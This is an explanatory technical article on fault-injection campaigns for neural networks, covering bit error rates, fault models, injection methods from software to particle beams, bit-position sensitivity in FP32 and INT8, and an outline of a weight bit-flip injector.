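# Fault-injection campaigns on neural networks: choosing bit error rates, repeating trials and reporting the loss of top-1 accuracy

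## What a fault-injection campaign measures

Engineers use fault injection to test how a system handles hardware errors. They introduce errors on purpose and record what happens. A fault-injection campaign is a planned set of such runs. In a neural network, the usual error is a bit flip, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0, and engineers usually measure how much worse the network then performs its task. These campaigns matter most for networks in cars, satellites, medical devices and low-power chips, where the hardware may not be fully reliable and a wrong answer can have serious consequences.

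An image classifier computes a score for each possible class, such as "truck" or "frog", and predicts the class with the highest score. Its weights are numbers set during training, which the hardware keeps in memory and reuses for every image. Its activations are intermediate results that it computes afresh for each image. A corrupted weight can therefore affect every image until it is rewritten, while a brief error in an activation ordinarily affects only one image.

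Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy with no faults, and the accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under faults, in percentage points. The floor is the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. A network that gives the same answer to every image also scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, so accuracy near chance does not necessarily mean that the outputs look random.

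### Where bit errors come from

Radiation is the best-known source of bit flips. A single energetic particle can deposit enough charge in a circuit to flip a bit without damaging anything, which engineers call a soft error. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put Google's Trillium TPU, a machine-learning chip, in a proton beam to simulate low-Earth orbit. The chip's stacked memory began to behave irregularly only after a cumulative dose of 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad they expect over a five-year mission. Single particles corrupted about one result per 17 rad. At the expected 150 rad a year and one inference per second, they estimate on the order of one wrong result in 3 million.

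Such errors often produce a wrong output with no crash or warning, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded a case while irradiating a board that was repeatedly classifying ten CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers were still occurring when a scheduled reload of the chip ended the observation, and the component that failed has not been identified.

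Ageing causes errors more gradually. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how electrical stress leaves defects in a transistor and raises its threshold voltage, by close to 50 millivolts after about ten years. The transistor then switches more slowly, and the circuit captures a wrong value once a signal takes longer than one clock cycle to cross it. The same wear can produce errors within hours if the chip drops to a lower supply voltage, where a given threshold shift slows the transistor more. In their analysis of a complete network in hardware at 0.6 volts, an ageing level of 20 on a scale from 0 (fresh) to 100 (constant stress) caused a 50% drop in classification accuracy. Because these are timing errors in the logic, random flips in stored weights imitate them only loosely.

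Engineers can lower the voltage of a chip's memory to save energy, but below a certain voltage, written V<sub>min</sub>, memory cells start to fail. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) showed on 32 arrays of on-chip memory that the share of failing bits grows exponentially as the voltage falls. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) defines that share as the number of cells that fail on reading or writing, divided by the total number of cells in the memory. This is the bit error rate (BER) measured in a laboratory. In a fault-injection campaign, the bit error rate p is the probability that any given exposed bit flips.

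Flaws in the silicon make some chips compute incorrectly. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices in its data centres, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Some faulty devices pass their checks for months before they fail.

*A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) divides hardware faults by how long they last. A permanent fault is irreversible physical damage. Its standard model is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0 or always reads 1, whatever the system writes there. A transient fault comes from a passing disturbance, and its standard model is the bit flip, which lasts until the next write to that cell. A bit flip always changes the stored value, but a stuck-at-0 fault has no effect on a bit that was already 0.

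The word "transient" can mislead because it describes the disturbance, while the damage can last. If a device loads its weights once and then runs for months, a weight flipped by a particle stays wrong for all of that time. Low-voltage errors fit neither label well. In Stutz and colleagues' model, these errors are tied to particular cells, and a cell that fails at one voltage also fails at every lower one.

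### What one flipped bit does to a weight

How much harm a flip does depends first on how the hardware writes the number down. The 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) works like scientific notation in base 2. Bit 31 is the sign. Bits 23 to 30 hold the exponent, which sets the magnitude, and bits 0 to 22 hold the mantissa, which supplies the digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × (1 + mantissa / 2<sup>23</sup>) × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup>.

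An 8-bit integer format (INT8) stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent. The network multiplies that number by a fixed step size to recover the weight. Converting weights to such a format is called quantization.

In FP32, a weight of 0.15625 is stored as 1.25 × 2<sup>−3</sup>, so the exponent field holds 124. In INT8 with a step of 1/128, which covers weights from −1 to just under 1, the same weight is stored as the integer 20, or 00010100 in binary. The table's calculation for this one weight assumes that the integers use two's complement, the usual scheme, in which the top bit counts as −128.

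| Format | Bit that flips | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Bit 0, lowest of the mantissa | 0.156250015 | +0.000000015 |
| FP32 | Bit 30, highest of the exponent | about 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> | about +5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> |
| INT8 | Bit 0, lowest | 0.1640625 | +0.0078125 |
| INT8 | Bit 7, highest (sign) | −0.84375 | −1 |

The low flip in FP32 is practically harmless. The high flip multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>, which can make it large enough to overwhelm everything the network computes afterwards. In INT8, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight about half a million times more than it does in FP32, but no single flip can change the weight by more than 1, half the width of the representable range. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) notes that in fixed-point formats, too, flips in the high-order and sign bits generally reduce accuracy far more than flips in the lowest bit.

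The effect of a bit flip depends on the stored value as well as the bit's position. Bit 30 is 0 in every FP32 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights in a typical network, so flipping it makes the number enormous. In a number of magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that flipping the same bit position in one layer of a small network barely changed accuracy for some ranges of activation values and cut it sharply for others.

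### Two questions, two kinds of campaign

A designer may want to know how accuracy falls as errors become more frequent, or how likely one random fault is to cause a failure. These questions call for different experiments.

A bit error rate (BER) sweep measures how accuracy changes as the error rate rises. The injector flips each exposed bit with probability p, the bit error rate. A fault pattern is one random draw of which bits flip, and a trial is one evaluation of the test images under that pattern. Accuracy is averaged over several trials at the same p, and repeating this at increasing rates gives a curve that falls from clean accuracy towards chance.

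Designers need that curve when they can choose the error rate. Stutz and colleagues used it in 2021 to set memory voltage. If a network tolerates a bit error rate of 1%, the memory can run at a voltage that saves roughly 30% of its energy. With training methods that make the weights more robust to bit flips, they saved about 20% on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and about 30% with 4-bit weights while losing less than 2 points. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) uses the same trade-off to decide what to protect, counting how many of the lowest-order bits can be left unprotected before a vision model loses more than one percentage point of accuracy.

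Some "fault rates" in the literature are not bit error rates. *RAPID-DNN* defines the rate as the probability that the injector selects a given number, in which it then corrupts exactly one bit. For 8-bit numbers with the bit drawn at random, a 1% rate under this definition equals 0.125% per bit, so comparing it with a bit error rate without converting introduces a factor-of-eight error.

A single-fault campaign addresses the second question. Each run contains one fault, and the result is a failure rate, the share of injected faults that cause a failure under a stated definition. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) ran one on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that sorts satellite images into ten classes with a clean accuracy of 97.9%. They flipped one random bit in the FP32 weights, measured accuracy on 1,000 images, restored the weight, and did this 16,538 times. By their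 definition, 485 of the flips (2.93%) caused a failure. Of these failures, 450 were catastrophic, meaning that accuracy fell below 20% or the network produced infinities and undefined values.

Engineers use failure rates of this kind to support safety arguments. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) connects them to the rules that govern safety-critical systems, such as the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. An engineer who knows how often faults strike a device can multiply that frequency by the failure rate to estimate how often the device will fail in service, provided that faults arrive one at a time. Running the same kind of campaign separately on each layer or bit position shows where protection would help most. In ViT-Tiny, for instance, the top exponent bit accounted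 for nearly all the failures.

Neither result can replace the other. Suppose that each catastrophic flip in the ViT-Tiny campaign left the network at 10%, the chance level. The average accuracy drop per flip would then be about 2.4 points, which looks like mild damage, although more than 95% of the flips did not reduce accuracy and a few reduced it to chance. Similarly, a failure rate for single faults does not give the accuracy under a thousand simultaneous flips, since their effects combine. Bhaduri and colleagues object that BER sweeps come without statistical guarantees. This fairly describes common practice, but a sweep with enough trials at each rate can also provide confidence intervals.

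### The steps in order

Both kinds of campaign follow the same loop. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes it for single stuck-at faults, and with small changes it also works for sweeps.

1. Fix the network, its number format and the test images. Run the network without faults and record the clean accuracy and the prediction for each image. Engineers call this the golden run.
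2. Decide which faults are possible. All the faults that this choice allows form the fault population. Draw one fault from it, or for a sweep one fault pattern at the chosen p.
3. Inject the fault by changing the selected bit or bits.
4. Run the test images through the faulty network.
5. Compare the outcome with the golden run and log the difference.
6. Remove the fault, so that the next run starts from the original values.
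7. Repeat from the second step until there are enough runs, then compute the average accuracy or the failure rate.

Step 5 can compare the faulty predictions with the correct labels, which gives the accuracy drop, or with the golden predictions, in which case each changed top-1 prediction counts as an SDC-1. The two measures can differ, since a fault that makes five correct predictions wrong and five wrong ones correct leaves accuracy unchanged but causes ten SDC-1 events.

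### Why nobody tests every fault

Exhaustive testing is possible for very small networks. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) injected every stuck-at fault in the weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one at a time. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, with two stuck-at faults per bit, for a total of 17,174,144 faults. Its campaign took about 37 days. The campaign for MobileNetV2, which has 141 million faults, took about 54 days.

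ViT-Tiny has 176.8 million weight bits. Bhaduri and colleagues estimate that injecting a fault into every one, at ten seconds per injection, would take 56 years on their desktop processor. A hundred such machines would finish in about seven months, but ViT-Tiny is small by current standards, and the results would apply to only one version of the network, since even an update to the weights can change them. Activation faults further increase the number of possible faults, because each input image produces its own set of values to corrupt.

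Exhaustive testing also covers only single faults. ViT-Tiny has about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible pairs of flipped bits, and a sweep at a BER of one in a million flips about 177 bits at once. Sweeps therefore always use random fault patterns. For single faults, the usual substitute for exhaustive testing is statistical fault injection, which injects a random sample of the possible single faults, large enough to meet a stated margin of error and confidence level.

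## Choosing which faults to inject

A campaign can only find failures caused by the kinds of faults it injects. The fault model specifies which values the faults affect, how long they last, how many bits they change together and which bit positions they can change. The designer must also choose how to produce the faults, with methods ranging from changing a number in a Python program to placing the chip in a particle beam. On the same network, these choices can change the measured failure rate by a factor of ten or more.

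### Weights, activations or accumulators

Weights are the easiest target, because one flipped bit can stay in place while the injector runs every test image, so a single run can give an accuracy over the whole test set. Activations take more work, as Bires and colleagues explain, because the value at a given location depends on the input image. The injector has to pick an image as well as a location, then change the value partway through the computation, and each run gives only one prediction.

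Flipping a bit in a weight imitates an error in the memory that holds the model, and flipping a bit in an activation imitates an error in the buffers that hold intermediate results. Neither imitates an error in the circuits that do the arithmetic. Many AI chips do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply an activation by a weight, add the product to a running total and pass data to their neighbours. The running total is kept in a register called an accumulator, which is wider than the inputs so that large sums fit.

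Accumulators can be far more sensitive to bit flips than the registers around them. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated a systolic array with 8-bit weights and activations and 32-bit accumulators. In each run they flipped one random register bit at a random clock cycle. Up to about 25% of accumulator flips changed the predicted class in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and up to 30% did in LeNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the prediction. The high bits of a 32-bit total can shift the result much further than any bit of an 8-bit number. An accumulator also holds its total through many additions, which leaves more time for an error to occur in it.

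How often a flip changes the predicted class depends on the network as well as the register. When LeNet classified handwritten digits instead of CIFAR-10 photographs, at most about 2.5% of accumulator flips changed the class. Jonckers and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR-10 version has smaller margins between classes, since its clean accuracy is 70.8%, compared with 98.6% for the digit version. That is plausible, but the two versions differ in both task and accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

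A register in the array holds a copy of a weight for only a short time, unlike the memory behind it, so the low figure for 8-bit registers does not mean that errors in stored weights are harmless.

Some vulnerable hardware bits have no counterpart in the network. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes two one-bit control signals in each unit of Gemmini, an open-source systolic array. If a fault clears the signal that marks incoming data as valid, the unit skips an addition. If a fault wrongly sets the signal that moves totals down the array, the unit overwrites its own total with the one from the unit above. The error then spreads to every unit below it in the column. Flipping bits in weights or activations does not reproduce this directly.

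The right target depends partly on what the hardware already protects. Many chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which use extra check bits to repair most single-bit errors. For this reason, *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) leaves memories and caches out of its fault model for graphics processors (GPUs) and injects faults into the values that instructions compute. On a low-cost device without ECC, stored weights would be a more natural place to start.

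### Transient flips or stuck-at faults

Of the two stuck-at faults for each stored weight bit, one changes nothing and the other has the same effect as a flip. If a campaign samples both equally and the weights stay in place, its failure rate must be half the rate for flips. The 2.93% failure rate that Bhaduri and colleagues measured for flips in ViT-Tiny would therefore become about 1.5% for stuck-at faults, though the network would be no less fragile. Half of the 17 million stuck-at faults that Ruospo and colleagues injected into ResNet-20 could not have changed anything.

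This shortcut fails for activations, and for any memory whose contents change during use. A cell stuck at 1 is harmless for some stored values and harmful for others, and stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults can have very different effects. Engineers at AMD measured this in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*. They evaluated language models mainly by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Forcing the sign bit of intermediate values to 0 could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold, while forcing it to 1 raised perplexity less than 1.1-fold. These values are mostly negative or near zero, so making them all negative changes little.

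The polarity effect also depends on how many values the fault affects. In the 16-bit floating-point format FP16, bit 10 is the lowest exponent bit. Forcing it to 1 in 0.1% of the values multiplied perplexity by only 1.05, but doing so in 5% of the values multiplied it by 30. Forcing it to 0 was benign at every rate tested. Pooling the two polarities into one stuck-at figure can hide differences of this size, so a campaign on activations should report them separately.

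The physical cause of a fault usually settles whether to inject flips or stuck-at faults. The choice is less obvious for a particle strike on logic, which first produces a brief pulse of current rather than a stored error. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a neutron test of a brain-inspired chip design, treats such pulses as hard to isolate in practice. Once a storage element captures a pulse, the result looks like a memory error in one or more bits. This makes it reasonable to model pulses as flips, but it doesn't justify assuming that only one bit changes.

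Stuck-at faults in activations also take more computation to simulate, because the injector has to apply them every time the network uses the faulty location, for every image, instead of changing one value once.

### Independent or clustered errors

The simplest fault pattern flips every bit independently with the same probability p. Real errors can arrive in groups, since one particle can upset several neighbouring memory cells. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulate such strikes on stored 8-bit weights by flipping a run of m adjacent bits at a random location. They draw m from 1 to 256 with probability proportional to m<sup>−2.2</sup>. About 33% of strikes flip more than one bit, and a few long runs raise the mean to 2.65 bits.

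Ma and Bloom chose the exponent of 2.2 to match the share of multi-cell upsets that an earlier study got from a simulator. The true share depends on the particle's energy and angle and on the chip's materials, so a designer who adopts this model should also try other exponents.

Clustering makes the bit error rate ambiguous. With an average of 2.65 flips per strike, one strike per million bits gives a bit error rate of about 2.65 per million, if strikes rarely overlap. A campaign that counts each strike as one flipped bit would understate the bit error rate and make the network look more fragile at a given rate than it is.

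Flipping several adjacent bits in a number is often only slightly worse than flipping one. The AMD engineers repeated their bit-position tests with two and three neighbouring bits. In FP16, the most sensitive of their models tolerated a flip in any of the six lowest bits. That number fell to five for pairs and four for triples. The highest flipped bit causes most of the damage, so flipping extra bits matters mainly when they include a higher one.

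Clustering matters much more when a campaign tests error protection. Common forms of ECC correct only one error per memory word. With independent errors at a BER of one in a million, a given 64-bit word has about a two-in-a-billion chance of containing two or more flips, so the ECC would look almost perfect. In Ma and Bloom's model, a third of strikes flip at least two adjacent bits, and most of those strikes would cause multiple errors in the same word if each word's bits sat side by side. Chip designers can reduce the problem by interleaving words so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. A realistic clustered campaign therefore needs the memory's physical layout as well as the distribution of burst sizes.

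### Software, circuit simulation or a particle beam

Producing the same bit flip can take little effort or a great deal, depending on how much of the hardware the engineer includes. The main options are below.

| Method | Where the fault enters | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A weight or activation in the program that runs the network | Lowest; needs no hardware details | Leaves out how the chip spreads or hides the fault |
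| Architecture level | Registers, buffers or instruction results | Moderate; tied to one type of processor | Includes some spreading; misses hidden circuits |
| Circuit simulation | Registers and signals in the chip's design files | Very high for a whole chip | High for the simulated design |
| Emulation on a programmable chip | Selected parts of a working copy of the design | Hardware and engineering time | Real logic, but artificial faults |
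| Radiation beam | Any part of the chip in the beam | Scarce beam time and special equipment | Real faults, but little view of their cause |

*NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between speed and hardware detail. Software injection is the fastest method and works with almost any network, but it ignores the hardware. Register-transfer level (RTL) simulation follows the fault through the chip by modeling what every register holds at each clock cycle, but it is so slow that engineers mostly use it for small modules.

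Circuit simulation can be extremely slow. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, put the time for an RTL campaign on one GPU matrix multiplication at 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. More recent tools avoid most of this work. When Tonetto and colleagues simulated a complete chip with an 8-by-8 systolic array, the first layer of ResNet-50 took 1 hour and 16 minutes. Simulating only the array cut that to about six seconds.

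They then simulated only the small block of the matrix multiplication that contains the fault and ran everything else in ordinary software. Across ten networks, their campaigns took an average of 9.91 hours, compared with 9.55 hours for software injection alone, and the average slowdown was 6%. For systolic arrays with available design files, run time is therefore no longer a strong reason to settle for software flips. The method does not help with commercial chips whose designs are secret, and it covers faults only in the array, not in the rest of the chip.

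Architecture-level tools offer a compromise for those chips. NVIDIA's SASSIFI changes register values while a program runs on a real GPU. Bolchini and colleagues found it slow for large networks, with a single run of the object detector YOLOv3 taking more than 15 minutes. They used it to inject faults into each basic operation of a network, catalogued the resulting patterns of wrong values, and replayed those patterns in software. The replay matched SASSIFI's effects on YOLOv3 with about 99% accuracy and ran about six times faster. The comparison was with SASSIFI itself, so the replay also misses any effects that SASSIFI misses.

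Faults can also be injected into an emulated accelerator. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes an 8-bit version of NVDLA, an open accelerator design, running ResNet-18 on a programmable chip. Extra circuits force chosen multipliers to a value such as 0, 1 or −1, and the most flexible version adds 0.71% more logic blocks. In 210 injections on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell further as the number of faulty multipliers grew, whichever value the circuits forced. This method suits the study of lasting faults in arithmetic units, which a campaign on stored weights would miss.

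Beam tests are the only option in which particle strikes, rather than the experimenter, determine the faults. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutrons at laboratories in the UK and the US, at hundreds of millions of times the natural rate at sea level. Each network needed at least 24 hours of effective testing, and automatic switches restarted machines that crashed. The team kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would seldom affect the same run. In every configuration, crashes and hangs were more common than silent data corruption. A campaign that only edits weights does not reproduce most of those crashes, so it cannot fully show how often the device will fail.

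Beam tests trade generality for realism. Memon and colleagues tested one accelerator on ten fixed images, and their results provide no estimate of CIFAR-10 accuracy under radiation or of how much individual boards differ. They could not identify the failed component, partly because even the narrower of their two beams may have reached the board's main memory, and their memory test covered only 10 megabytes of it. They did all the wide-beam runs after the narrow-beam runs, so the order could also have affected the comparison.

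### Which bits are eligible

Whatever the method, the designer must choose which bit positions the injector may flip. For FP32 weights, this choice can matter more than any other, because nearly all of the danger comes from one of the 32 bits. The clearest evidence is from SENTRY, Bhaduri and colleagues' framework for testing vision transformers in stages.

The first stage is the ViT-Tiny campaign of 16,538 flips described earlier. For each flip, the injector picked one of the network's parameter arrays at random, then one number within it and one of that number's 32 bits. The table sorts the flips by outcome.

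| Outcome | Flips | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite or undefined values | 98 | Yes |
| Accuracy below 20% | 352 | Yes |
| Accuracy between 20% and 50% | 15 | Yes |
| Accuracy of at least 50%, but a drop beyond the set tolerance | 20 | Yes |
| Smaller drop | 234 | No |
| No drop | 15,819 | No |

The overall failure rate was 2.93%, with a 99% confidence interval from 2.60% to 3.27%. Counting the 234 smaller drops as failures would raise the rate to 4.35%. Most flips had no measurable effect.

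Later stages use this rate to plan smaller campaigns on individual layers, components and bit positions. The final normalization layer, which rescales values just before the classifier, had a failure rate of 11.11%, compared with 1.79% to 4.29% for the transformer blocks, which make up most of the network. The normalization layer holds only 384 of the 5.5 million parameters, but each one scales or shifts one dimension of every part of the image, and no later layer can dampen the error.

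The differences between bit positions were much larger.

| Bits | Flips tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 (mantissa) | 115 | 0 | 0% |
| 23–29 (lower exponent bits) | 1,421 | 8 | 0.56% |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 514 | 449 | 87.35% |
| 31 (sign) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Five flips of the sign bit are too few to support any conclusion. If the true failure rate were as high as 45%, all five flips would still be harmless about one time in 20. Bhaduri and colleagues' second campaign, on the larger ViT-Small with CIFAR-100, gives better evidence. In that campaign, no failures occurred in 200 sign flips or 4,600 mantissa flips, while flips of bit 30 caused failures 87.73% of the time.

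Some researchers exclude bit 30 from injection. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision transformers on CIFAR-10 at bit error rates from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup>, but never flipped bit 30 because doing so often produces infinities and undefined values that persist through the network. Excluding bit 30 makes the experiment easier to run but omits the most dangerous fault.

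SENTRY's per-bit results allow an estimate of how much this changes. The calculation assumes that every eligible bit is equally likely to flip and uses zero for the mantissa and sign bits, where ViT-Tiny had no failures. With all 32 bits eligible, the average failure rate is

(87.35% + 7 × 0.563%) / 32 ≈ 2.85%,

which agrees well with the 2.93% from the first stage. Without bit 30, it is

(7 × 0.563%) / 31 ≈ 0.127%.

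Excluding one bit position therefore cuts the average failure rate by a factor of about 22, or roughly twentyfold.

This factor is uncertain because it depends on only eight failures in the lower exponent bits. Random variation in that count alone gives a 95% range of roughly 12 to 50. Other estimates from the same study are lower. Subtracting bit 30's contribution from the measured 2.93% gives a factor of about 14. For ViT-Small, where the overall rate was 3.18% and the lower exponent bits failed more often, the same subtraction gives about 7, and the per-bit rates give at most 11. The per-bit figures for ViT-Tiny therefore support a reduction of roughly twentyfold, but for other networks it is safer to expect about tenfold.

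Avoiding undefined values is also a weak reason to exclude bit 30. In the first stage of SENTRY, only 98 of the 485 failures produced infinite or undefined values. More than three times as many left the network producing ordinary numbers but with an accuracy below 20%. An injector that skips bit 30 misses most of both groups. It is simpler to keep the bit eligible and count an undefined output as a wrong answer, since the device has failed to classify the image.

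Excluding bit 30 may have hidden some of the benefit of Baradaran and colleagues' method. They replace the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, which detects any odd number of flips, and set damaged weights to zero. This check would catch a lone flip in bit 30. Including the bit would make the unprotected networks fail at lower error rates, while adding comparatively little damage to the protected ones.

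Restricting the eligible bits makes sense when the hardware protects some bits more than others. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* describes a memory design that fully protects the sign and exponent but leaves some low-order bits unprotected. A campaign for that memory should concentrate on the exposed bits. The study also shows that adding Gaussian noise to the values is a poor substitute for flipping bits. At equal variance in an image generator, flips reduced image quality by 28 to 40 decibels more than Gaussian noise did. Flips in high bits cause rare but very large changes, which disrupt a network much more than the same variance spread over many values.

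### Do random flips predict what hardware does?

When researchers flip random bits in software, they assume that real hardware fails in a similar way. They have checked this assumption against measured memory errors, circuit simulations and beam tests, and the results differ.

The memory comparison is the most favourable. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz and colleagues (2021) used error maps from two real chips running at reduced voltage. The failing cells looked close to random on the first chip, but on the second they lined up along columns and tended to turn 0s into 1s. The team trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand independent random flips, then placed its weights at various positions in each memory map.

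| Chip | Bit error rate | Average top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, scattered errors | about 0.86% | 92.96% |
| 1, scattered errors | about 2.75% | 90.63% |
| 2, errors along columns | about 0.14% | 94.00% |
| 2, errors along columns | about 1.08% | 91.00% |

At a BER of 1.08%, the second chip reduced accuracy nearly as much as the first did at 2.75%, probably because of how the weights are laid out in memory. If each row holds eight 8-bit weights, a bad column affects the same bit position in one weight of every row. When that position is the highest bit, a single column can cause large errors in thousands of weights. Two chips with the same BER can therefore produce different accuracies, and a model of independent flips would underestimate the second chip's accuracy loss.

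Even so, a network trained on independent flips kept 91% accuracy on a chip whose flips were not independent. Stutz and colleagues argue for the simple model partly because measuring each chip takes special equipment and a detailed error map may describe only that chip. When they trained another network on one fixed pattern at a BER of 2.5%, its classification error was 7.4% under that pattern and 61.6% under random patterns at the same BER. A measured map is better for predicting one chip's accuracy, while random patterns are better for supporting a claim about chips in general.

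Software bit flips look less accurate when compared with circuit simulation. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults, in software and in RTL simulation, into ten 8-bit networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the top-1 prediction (the SDC-1 definition). The table shows four of the networks and the average for all ten, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

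| Network | Critical faults, software | Critical faults, circuit simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| Average of ten networks | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

Software injection overstated the danger for every network. Tonetto and colleagues attribute the gap to masking in the hardware. A fault in a register may have no effect, for example when the array multiplies the damaged weight by zero. Software injection skips this stage and starts with an error that has already reached the network's data. The factor by which it overstated the danger ranged from 1.6 to 10.9, so an engineer cannot correct software results by dividing them all by five.

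Injecting only single-bit flips can understate the rate of critical errors. In beam experiments published in 2022, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on a GPU and called an error critical if it changed which objects the network detected. They compared the beam results with four kinds of software fault: a single flipped bit, a single random value, random values across 32 parallel threads, and zeros across 32 parallel threads. A mixture of the four came close to the beam results. Its rate of critical errors was 8.66 times that of single-bit flips in FP32 and 3.53 times in FP16.

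This is because one particle can disturb the GPU logic that schedules many threads, spreading the error across a row or block of the output matrix. Most of the matrix multiplications corrupted in the beam had more than one wrong value, whereas single-bit flips in the same multiplication always corrupted exactly one. ECC did little to stop the larger errors because it protects memory, not scheduling. In YOLOv1, an older detector, 61% of silent errors changed the detections with ECC on, compared with 8% with ECC off, because the errors ECC removed were mostly ones that would have been harmless.

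The match between the mixture and the beam results deserves some caution because, to save time, the team injected software faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Those images may be unusually easy to disturb, which would raise the error rates measured in software. The large gap between single-bit flips and the mixture is more convincing, because both used the same images.

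The two studies are compatible because they measure different parts of the problem. Tonetto and colleagues count every fault in the array, including those that disappear before they reach the network's data. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues start with errors in the results of instructions, where a single flipped bit is often too mild a model of the error. Flipping bits in software can therefore overstate how often hardware faults have consequences and understate how serious those consequences are. Which effect is larger depends on the chip, so a failure rate measured in software is not, on its own, a sound estimate of the failure rate in service.

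Many researchers accept this and defend simple flips on other grounds. Bires and colleagues want to estimate a failure rate with fewer injections, and they say they are not trying to judge whether the fault model is realistic. For their purpose, they need a set of faults that they can describe completely and, for a small network, test exhaustively. This defense is convincing for comparisons between sampling methods. The methods all estimate the same number, so the best is the one that gets closest with a given number of injections, whether or not real chips fail that way.

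The defence is weaker for comparisons between networks. The rank correlation between the software rates and the circuit rates of Tonetto and colleagues' ten networks is about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. Software injection separates fragile networks from robust ones reasonably well, but it can get individual pairs wrong. For example, DeiT-T looks almost four times as fragile as MobileNetV2 in software but is slightly more robust in the circuit simulation.

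Comparisons between protection methods need the most care, because a fault model can favor one of the methods. Baradaran and colleagues' injector selects weights at random and flips a single bit in each. A parity bit catches every such error but misses two flips in the same weight, which a small cluster of faults can produce. Random flips also don't show how a network would withstand a deliberate attack. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an attack that made an 8-bit ResNet-18 malfunction by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million.

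For accidental faults, a designer can check a comparison of protection methods with little extra work by repeating it with pairs of adjacent bit flips and with errors aligned along memory columns. If the same method performs best each time, the simple fault model probably did not determine the result.

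## Building and checking the injector

An injector for stored weights needs only a few dozen lines of code, but its bugs are hard to notice because flipping too few bits, or flipping them in the wrong places, still produces a smooth, believable accuracy curve. In the outline below, N is the number of exposed bits, and a tensor is an array of numbers such as one layer's weights.

```
load the clean model and switch it to inference mode
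save a copy of everything the model stores
run the test images and save the clean predictions

for each bit error rate p:
    for each trial:
        draw K from a binomial distribution (N bits, probability p)
        draw K different positions from 0 to N - 1
        for each position:
            find its tensor, its element and its bit number b
            stored value = stored value XOR 2^b
        run the test images
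        log p, the positions, the accuracy and any undefined outputs
        restore the saved values and check them
```

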